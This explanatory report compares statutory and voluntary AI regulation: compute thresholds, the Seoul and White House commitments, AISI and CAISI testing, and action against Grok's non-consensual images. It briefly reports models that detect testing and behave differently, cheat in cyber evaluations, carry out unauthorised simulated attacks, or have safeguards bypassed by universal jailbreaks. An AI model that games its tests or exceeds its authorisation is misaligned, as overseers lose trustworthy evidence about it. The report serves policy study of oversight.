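# Statutory and non-statutory regulation of AI risk by national governments, and how they cooperate internationally

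## What separates statutory from non-statutory regulation of AI?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Statutory regulation rests on legislation, which companies must obey and a public body can enforce. Non-statutory regulation uses guidance, published principles, company promises and agreements. These add no legal duties, and companies that ignore them face no penalty. Most countries use some of each. The United Kingdom has relied on non-statutory oversight, while the European Union (EU) has a detailed statute, the AI Act. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, although some states have passed their own AI laws.

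In practice the line blurs. Some AI statutes carry no penalties for companies, and some voluntary codes have large fines standing behind them.

### Statutes, duties and powers

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Statutes seldom contain all the detail, so they often authorise ministers or other bodies to supply it. British lawyers call the statute primary legislation and the later rules secondary legislation. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* defines the latter as law that someone other than parliament makes under powers from a "parent" Act. The parent Act specifies who may make the rules and what those rules may or must do, as the Hansard Society explains. In the EU, the AI Act similarly empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to evaluate AI models, and a 2026 implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets out the detailed arrangements.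 A government can therefore pass an AI law before the detailed rules needed to apply it exist. A framework law defers the most, setting goals and institutions but leaving most duties, or all penalties, to later rules.

A regulator is a public body that supervises an activity and enforces the rules on it. Legislation can impose a statutory duty on a company, such as reporting accidents, and can give the regulator a statutory power over the company, such as inspecting its records. Without a power to check that the company is meeting its duty, the regulator has to rely on the company's honesty.

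Powers run from mild to severe, roughly in this order:

1. Ask for information or cooperation. Any government can do this without a law, and the company can decline.
2. Demand documents, with a deadline and a penalty for false or missing answers.
3. Test the product, through the regulator's own staff or outside experts.
4. Order changes to the product or to the way the company manages its risks.
5. Fine the company.
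6. Withdraw the product from the market.
7. License the product, so that the company may not sell it until the regulator approves.

The ranking is only rough, because a rich company may mind a fine less than an order to change its product. Licensing also puts the burden on the company, which must get a licence before it can start selling, whereas with every other power the regulator has to act to stop a product.

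The AI Act gives the European Commission all of these powers, except licensing, over companies that build general-purpose models (Article 91 for documents, Article 92 for testing, Article 93 for changes and withdrawal, and Article 101 for fines). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the basis for the others, since officials who do not know what a model can do cannot judge whether its builder is meeting its duties. A legal right to test does not remove the limits of testing itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) explains that an evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that some recent models detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

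### A scale of instruments

Governments package duties and powers in a handful of common forms. The table places them in rising order of legal force.

| Instrument | What stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Persuasion | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework |
| Company commitment | The company's reputation | Promises by AI companies at the 2024 Seoul summit |
| Signed testing agreement | The agreed terms and continuing goodwill | A developer's agreement to give a government institute early access to a model |
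| Framework law without penalties | A legal basis for requests, and publicity | Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 |
| Code of practice that helps prove compliance with a law | The penalties in that law, at one remove | The EU's code for general-purpose AI |
| Binding duty with fines | A regulator or court that can impose the fine | California's SB 53 |
| Licence | No approval, no sale | US authorisation of medical devices |

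Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation does, even though it carries no penalty. Singapore's frameworks, for example, give companies operational advice, and the government can update them faster than it could amend a statute.

The EU's code of practice is harder to classify. The European Commission calls it a voluntary tool, but it is a way to show compliance with duties that bind every company in scope, including those that don't sign. Companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

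Companies' promises can also become legally binding. Under SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, a large developer must write and publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and it chooses much of the content. After publication, failing to follow the framework can cost the developer up to $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a company offers commitments during talks with the European Commission, the Commission can likewise make them binding by decision.

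Rost's ratings offer a rough check on the scale, though they are one analyst's judgements. He rated several arrangements on whether an outside body has the authority to correct or halt an AI system. He rated US medical-device regulation "strong" and the EU AI Act "adequate". He rated the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models but has no regulatory powers, "failing". Companies' own commitments rated slightly higher, at "strained", because companies can at least correct their own systems, though he concedes that a reviewer could give them a lower rating.

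### Whether a rule binds, and whom

Whether a rule is binding is a separate question from who has to follow it, though people often confuse the two. Model-level rules apply to the company that builds an AI model. Point-of-use regulation controls AI where it is used, such as in a hospital or a bank, through the regulator already responsible for that sector. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks US state legislation, SB 53 is novel because it places duties on "developers" such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas other AI bills had targeted "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools with their customers.

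Both statutory and non-statutory regulation can apply either to the developers of AI models or to the use of AI in particular sectors. The Seoul commitments apply to developers and are not legally binding. The UK's 2023 White Paper asks existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, within their own sectors, and these principles are not binding either. California's SB 53 places legal obligations on developers, while US medical-device law is binding where AI is used.

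The case for point-of-use regulation is that harm depends on context. Facial recognition carries far more risk in police hands than in an app that sorts holiday photographs, and a sector regulator knows the setting. The case for model-level rules is that one model can feed thousands of products, and some dangers belong to no sector, so a bank regulator, for example, would have little reason to look for them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by three such dangers: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. To qualify, the harm from a single incident must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

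A country can regulate both particular uses of AI and the models themselves. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies different provisions to "high-impact" uses in sensitive fields and to "high-performance" models. The EU AI Act also sets duties for both high-risk uses and model builders. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the duties for model builders, which range from technical documentation for all general-purpose models to risk assessment and incident reporting for the most capable.

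### Which models count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, says a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Companies can't determine with certainty from either description whether their models qualify, so legislators have added a numerical measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

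As an engineers' rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26.

The two thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model above 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. A lower figure of 10^23 helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines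 on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that models under that figure may still qualify. In California, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. The heavier Californian duties apply only to developers whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and outsiders may be able to check it. California's Department of Technology must weigh both qualities when it reviews the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. The objection is that compute measures the effort put into a model rather than the capability that makes it dangerous. If engineers learn to get the same capability from a tenth of the operations, a model that would once have been well above the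 threshold can fall below it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the threshold as initial, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. SB 53's findings likewise acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### A developer refuses a test

Suppose a developer called Marlow has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns €10 billion a year. A government institute asks to test the model for three weeks before release, including a version with few safety restrictions. Marlow refuses because the test would tie up staff and delay the launch. What the government can do next depends on which statutory or non-statutory instrument it has.

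With guidance alone, officials can ask again and a minister can complain in public. Marlow has broken nothing.

If Marlow had promised to allow such tests, the government could remind the press and Marlow's customers of the promise, which might hurt the company. But the promise would give nobody the power to make Marlow justify itself or to penalize it. A consumer-protection agency might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would be enforcing a separate law.

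A signed testing agreement may settle procedures and confidentiality in advance, which makes cooperation easier for a willing company. If a company is unwilling, AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release. According to Rost, no mechanism requires anyone to report a refusal to Parliament or the public, so Marlow's refusal might never become known.

Under a framework law like Japan's, the government has a legal basis to request information, issue guidance to Marlow and disclose its noncompliance. The government can go no further than disclosure, because Japan's Act sets no fines or criminal penalties for private companies.

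The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice as requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or no evaluator is available after reasonable efforts. So Marlow could turn the government institute away, hire another qualified evaluator and still honour the code. If it turned every evaluator away without meeting an exception, it would lose the easy way to prove compliance and would have to satisfy the Commission some other way.

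The effect of a binding duty depends on what it covers. SB 53 does not require an outside test. Marlow would have to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, but it could lawfully report that none did. California's Attorney General could sue over a missing test only if Marlow's published framework had promised one, and then for at most $1 million, which is less than an hour of Marlow's revenue. On outside testing, a voluntary agreement that a company honours achieves more for a government than SB 53 does.

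The AI Act is stronger here, because the Commission can seek access to the model itself and can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover for refusing, which would be €300 million for Marlow. But Marlow's lawyers could argue that this power begins only at release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. After release, the Commission could demand access, and could then restrict or withdraw the model.

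Under a licensing regime, Marlow cannot release its system without approval, which it cannot get if it refuses the test. The drawback is that every developer must wait for the regulator, and the regulator needs the skill to judge what developers submit. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI, and staff cuts of about 15% have raised doubts about its capacity to review more devices.

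### Why "has an AI law" is a poor measure

Japan has an AI Act and China, as of August 2026, had no standalone national AI law, but China's AI rules have more legal force. Companies in China face binding rules on synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-made content, and since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has also included AI provisions. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude more generally that statutory status and coercive enforcement are different features, and they compare each government's whole collection of laws, guidance and institutions instead of its best-known document.

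General powers can matter more than AI-specific ones. The United States has no comprehensive AI statute, but the Food and Drug Administration can recall an AI-enabled medical device under the same authority it uses for other devices. That authority predates the technology, but this doesn't make patients less protected.

Statutory regulation also depends on having authorities to enforce it. Rost reports that by early 2025, ahead of an August deadline, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. Companies in the other 24 faced the prospect of binding duties without both enforcement bodies in place.

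## What do governments obtain from AI companies by voluntary agreement?

Governments that lack powers over AI developers have asked for and received promises about how the companies will build and release models, and access to the models so that government scientists can test them. The promises have proved hard to check, and the access has depended on the goodwill of the companies and, in autumn 2026, of the US government.

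### The White House and Seoul commitments

The Biden administration secured the first major set of promises in July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The document is only three pages long. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies made eight commitments:

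1. Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities and flaws, which engineers call red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with governments and with one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-made sound and images.
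6. Publish what their models can and cannot do.
7. Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and help people learn about the technology.

The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A company could therefore stay slightly behind the leaders without the commitments ever applying to its models. The September version closed this loophole by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. President Trump later repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

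Sixteen companies made a different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The companies included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France and Zhipu AI of China, as well as the main American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level.

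The Seoul commitments include a promise to stop, and the White House text does not. But under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body decides whether a model has crossed one.

### How companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the original text. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

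The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what the companies would have done anyway, and the study cannot separate this from the effect of the commitments.

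Companies did best on marking AI-made content, with an average of 92%. Much of that score comes from companies that make no audio or image models and so met the indicators automatically. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 84%, more than on any other commitment. All 16 companies also reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. Only the lower figure fits its other data, because none of the remaining five companies got full marks and the average could not have exceeded 21%. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the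 US AI Safety Institute.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some points were easy to earn. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

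Still, the White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the researchers had to infer compliance from blog posts and technical reports. They recommend that signatories publish an account of what they have done, for example six months after signing. The White House has also not said how it will monitor companies under the voluntary accord it reached with them in September 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*.

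### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

A company can also change a promise it has been keeping. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up with the models' dangers. It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

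A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the less careful ones will reach the dangerous capabilities first, and the pause may have made nobody safer. But every developer in a close race can make this argument, and a close race is when a pledge to pause would be most useful. One company's promise cannot remove this difficulty, but a rule binding all the competitors would.

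Anthropic made the pledge to the public and did not need any government's permission to withdraw it. Even California's SB 53, which penalises a large developer for breaking its published framework, lets the developer revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

### How AISI tests a model

Testing gives a government its own evidence, so it does not have to rely on what companies choose to publish. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the same month it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Leading developers agreed to government testing at the summit, and by May 2024 AISI reported "real engagement" from them.

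AISI gets access to models before release through voluntary arrangements with each developer. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. Testers who can turn off safeguards or inspect a model's inner workings are more likely to discover what a determined attacker could get from it than testers who can only send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. For joint work on safeguards in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of how their protections worked.

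The tests concentrate on abilities that could cause severe harm. In chemistry and biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at tasks such as writing laboratory protocols. In cyber security, researchers give models hacking puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks to carry out. AISI found in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed significantly better than earlier models in the simulated attacks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish. Other teams try to get round a model's safeguards, or look for signs that it acts against its user's intentions.

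AISI did not intend its evaluations to certify models as safe, as techUK (2024), a British trade association, explained early on. The results can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI said it would publish only a selection of results and keep its methods confidential, because developers who knew the methods could manipulate the tests. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give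 a running commentary on which models it can test.

When AISI finds a weakness, it can suggest a remedy, and the developer decides whether to adopt it. Some evidence suggests that this works. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the UK's technology department (DSIT), reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours. But the testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and developers have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to AISI.

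### When a developer says no

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, although it had given it to similar bodies in the United States. This was the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The *Financial Times* revealed the exclusion. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

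It was unclear whether Anthropic's reported decision to skip UK pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1 was a policy or a one-off. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that the next launch would show which it was. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though a US government review had restricted that model to selected American organisations.

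The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. If so, any delay in giving AISI access was at least partly due to the US government's request.

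The UK regained access in October, after Narayan lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the US position. Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

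Britain therefore lost access for a few weeks, including during the launches, and got it back through diplomacy. AISI can still test a model after release, but by then customers are using it and the developer has less reason to pause to fix problems.

### AISI and its American counterpart

The US testing body has changed its name twice. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) adds that it also had to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation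 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Like AISI, CAISI has no power to demand a model, but its agreements do provide deep access. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, CAISI said that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other parts of government can take part.

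CAISI, the American body, has much less money than Britain's AISI. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year government loan, and AISI's at almost six times as much. At the end of November, the Associated Press (2026) used the $10 million figure and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

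| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | Less than a third of AISI's |
| Developers with announced agreements or collaborations | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Tests reported | More than 30 models by October 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
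| Publication in autumn 2026 | Regular but selective | Stopped |
| Head in autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete, director | Arvind Raman, acting director |

The numbers of tests do not show which body does more, because CAISI counted evaluations and may have evaluated the same model several times, whereas UK ministers count models. The UK figure is also only a minimum. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* that AISI had tested over 30 models, and gave the same number six months later in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (Narayan, 2026).

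The clearest difference between CAISI and AISI is how much of their work becomes public. According to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, a month after the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements from its website. A joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still appeared on AISI's website in July. Transformer also found that the safety documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI reported any privately.

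The American body is also more exposed to political pressure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Financial Express reports in *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press (AP) said in November that officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

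CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted their export in June 2026, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

AISI is not independent of ministers either, since it is part of the government and has no statute to protect it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which helps its findings reach the top of government but leaves little distance between the testers and the politicians. Parliament's hold on AISI is weak too. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that his House of Commons committee had asked in July to meet AISI, waited almost two months for an answer, and then received a date when its members were unavailable.

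### Mythos in London and Brussels

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview through voluntary access. Anthropic had limited the model's release to selected technology and security companies because it judged the model too capable at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. The European Commission had a detailed AI statute but still had no access by May, after "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

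AISI had examined the model despite having no powers, while the future enforcer had not. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

In May the Commission was also relying on goodwill, because its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August 2026. The comparison was therefore between two voluntary relationships, and it does not show that legal powers are useless for obtaining access. The British relationship was older, and Anthropic already knew the British team of testers.

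It is also unclear how hard the Commission had tried to get access to Mythos. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access, and gave no specifics when asked how it would keep such a model secure. A developer could reasonably worry about security before handing over a system that can break into computers. OpenAI, meanwhile, had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

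Britain did no better than the EU in a second case, the release of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model when the Commission's enforcement powers were a month old. If Anthropic's statement was accurate, neither the Commission nor AISI had access at that point. This is weak evidence of how strong the Commission's powers are, because the AI Act regulates models on the European market and Anthropic was not yet offering this one there. A government may find it hard to use either goodwill or law to get access to a model that has not left its home country.

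### Are voluntary arrangements enough?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue first that it is fast. AISI was testing models within months of its creation, whereas the EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. The models changed greatly in that time, and a testing agreement is much easier to revise than a statute.

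Trust is a reasonable argument for voluntary agreements. Companies have given testers models without safeguards and details of unreleased protections, and they might hand over only what the law requires if they expected a fine for whatever the testers found. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that companies can try different ways of meeting their commitments when they have no legal liability to minimise. In August 2026, Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

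The argument from expertise is weaker, because a regulator could employ the same strong researchers that AISI and CAISI have attracted. Pay is the harder problem for both voluntary and statutory bodies, since AI companies offer far more than governments do.

Critics reply that access is selective. Narayan's claim in August was out of date within weeks, and the company, or its government, chose which models AISI would miss. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute in this position "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. AISI has tested Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro without an agreement, because their developers publish the weights. But the most capable models are closed, and AISI most wants early access to those.

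The lack of follow-up is a more basic weakness, because better access would not fix it. In September 2026 AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already begun to release the model, and AISI could discuss the finding with the company but could not require a change. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that AISI's technical work was, in MLex's words, "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them.

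Competitive pressure affects companies' promises more than their willingness to allow testing. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the clearest case, since the new condition refers directly to competitors. A few weeks of outside testing burdens a developer much less than an open-ended pause, which may be why companies have continued to allow tests. They might become less willing if a test threatened to delay a launch by months.

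A British statute could address some of these weaknesses by requiring a developer to report a refusal, or to fix a serious flaw before selling a model in the UK. It would help less in a situation like September's, when the obstacle was reportedly a request from the White House. A British regulator could fine Anthropic or OpenAI, or keep their models off the British market, but the companies would still have to choose between complying with British law and doing what the White House asked.

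## How do regulators act against AI misuse under laws not written for AI?

Much of the harm that people do with AI was illegal before the technology existed. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message, and a company that mishandles personal data breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. A government with no AI statute can therefore still act against misuse. Several governments used existing laws in January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, to alter photographs of others so that they appeared undressed.

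### The laws that apply

Criminal law applies to the person who misuses the AI. In the UK it is an offence to possess a sexual image of a child, even if the image is artificial, or to share an intimate image of someone without their consent. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator. But the police have to find offenders one at a time, while a single chatbot can serve thousands of them.

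Online-safety law puts duties on the service instead. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and pornography sites to protect their users from illegal content, and Ofcom can fine those that don't. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that an AI-made picture a user posts on a social network counts as user-generated content, just as a photograph does. By January 2026, Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines. It had penalised one "nudification" site, which uses AI to make clothed people appear naked, for its weak age checks rather than for the images.

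Data-protection law applies more directly to the companies that build AI. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data, so a company that processes it needs a lawful reason and must treat the person fairly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces this law in the UK, can therefore examine how a developer trained a model as well as how people use it. But the law covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a model that is very good at breaking into computers but uses no personal data.

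Consumer law prohibits businesses from misleading their customers or treating them unfairly, so it could apply to a developer's false claims about safety. It protects the people shown in Grok's images less, because they may not have been customers of any business involved.

### The Grok images

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, builds Grok and offers it both as a standalone service and within X, which Musk also owns. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok remove a real person's clothes in a photograph with a short instruction. Some of the people were children, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

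The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini model judged ages from the images.

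The table compares how four authorities responded.

| | Legal basis | First steps in 2026 | Demand | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | Notices on 3 and 8 January, block on 11 January | Effective technical and moderation safeguards | Block lifted on 23 January |
| Indonesia | Privacy and image rights, as the ministry described them | Block on 10 January | Compliance with Indonesian law | Conditional return of access from 1 February |
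| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act 2023 | Letter on 5 January, investigation on 12 January | An explanation by 9 January, then answers to binding information requests | Evidence gathered, no provisional decision by mid-October |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Order to keep documents in early January, investigation on 26 January | Evidence that X had assessed and reduced the risks | Undecided in early December |

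### Blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia

Indonesia was the first of the four to restrict Grok. Its communications ministry had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photographs of Indonesian residents, and an official said such images risked violating privacy and image rights (Michigan Public, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator first wrote to X and xAI to demand safeguards, then blocked Grok because it considered their replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026). The regulator based its order on a 1998 law that prohibits obscene and offensive content online, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*.

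Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after 12 days, once it had met X's representatives and X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Indonesia began to restore access about three weeks after its block, once X had promised in writing to improve its services and prevent abuse. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* reports that the ministry attached conditions and called the arrangement "strict supervision".

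A block gives a company an immediate reason to negotiate, and neither government had to prove a breach in a long investigation first. But everyone loses the service, including people who use it to write emails. In Britain, Ofcom would need a court order to have X blocked, and it says the legal requirements are strict because of the effect on freedom of expression.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

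Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before it changed its service, took steps to keep such content from users, and removed it quickly. If X broke the law, Ofcom can order it to make changes and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Before doing either, Ofcom must send X a provisional decision with its evidence and consider X's reply.

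X changed Grok long before Ofcom reached that stage. By 15 January, three days after the investigation opened, X had said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom continued the investigation to find out what had gone wrong. It also used its legal powers to demand information and discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped age checks from the case to concentrate on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints.

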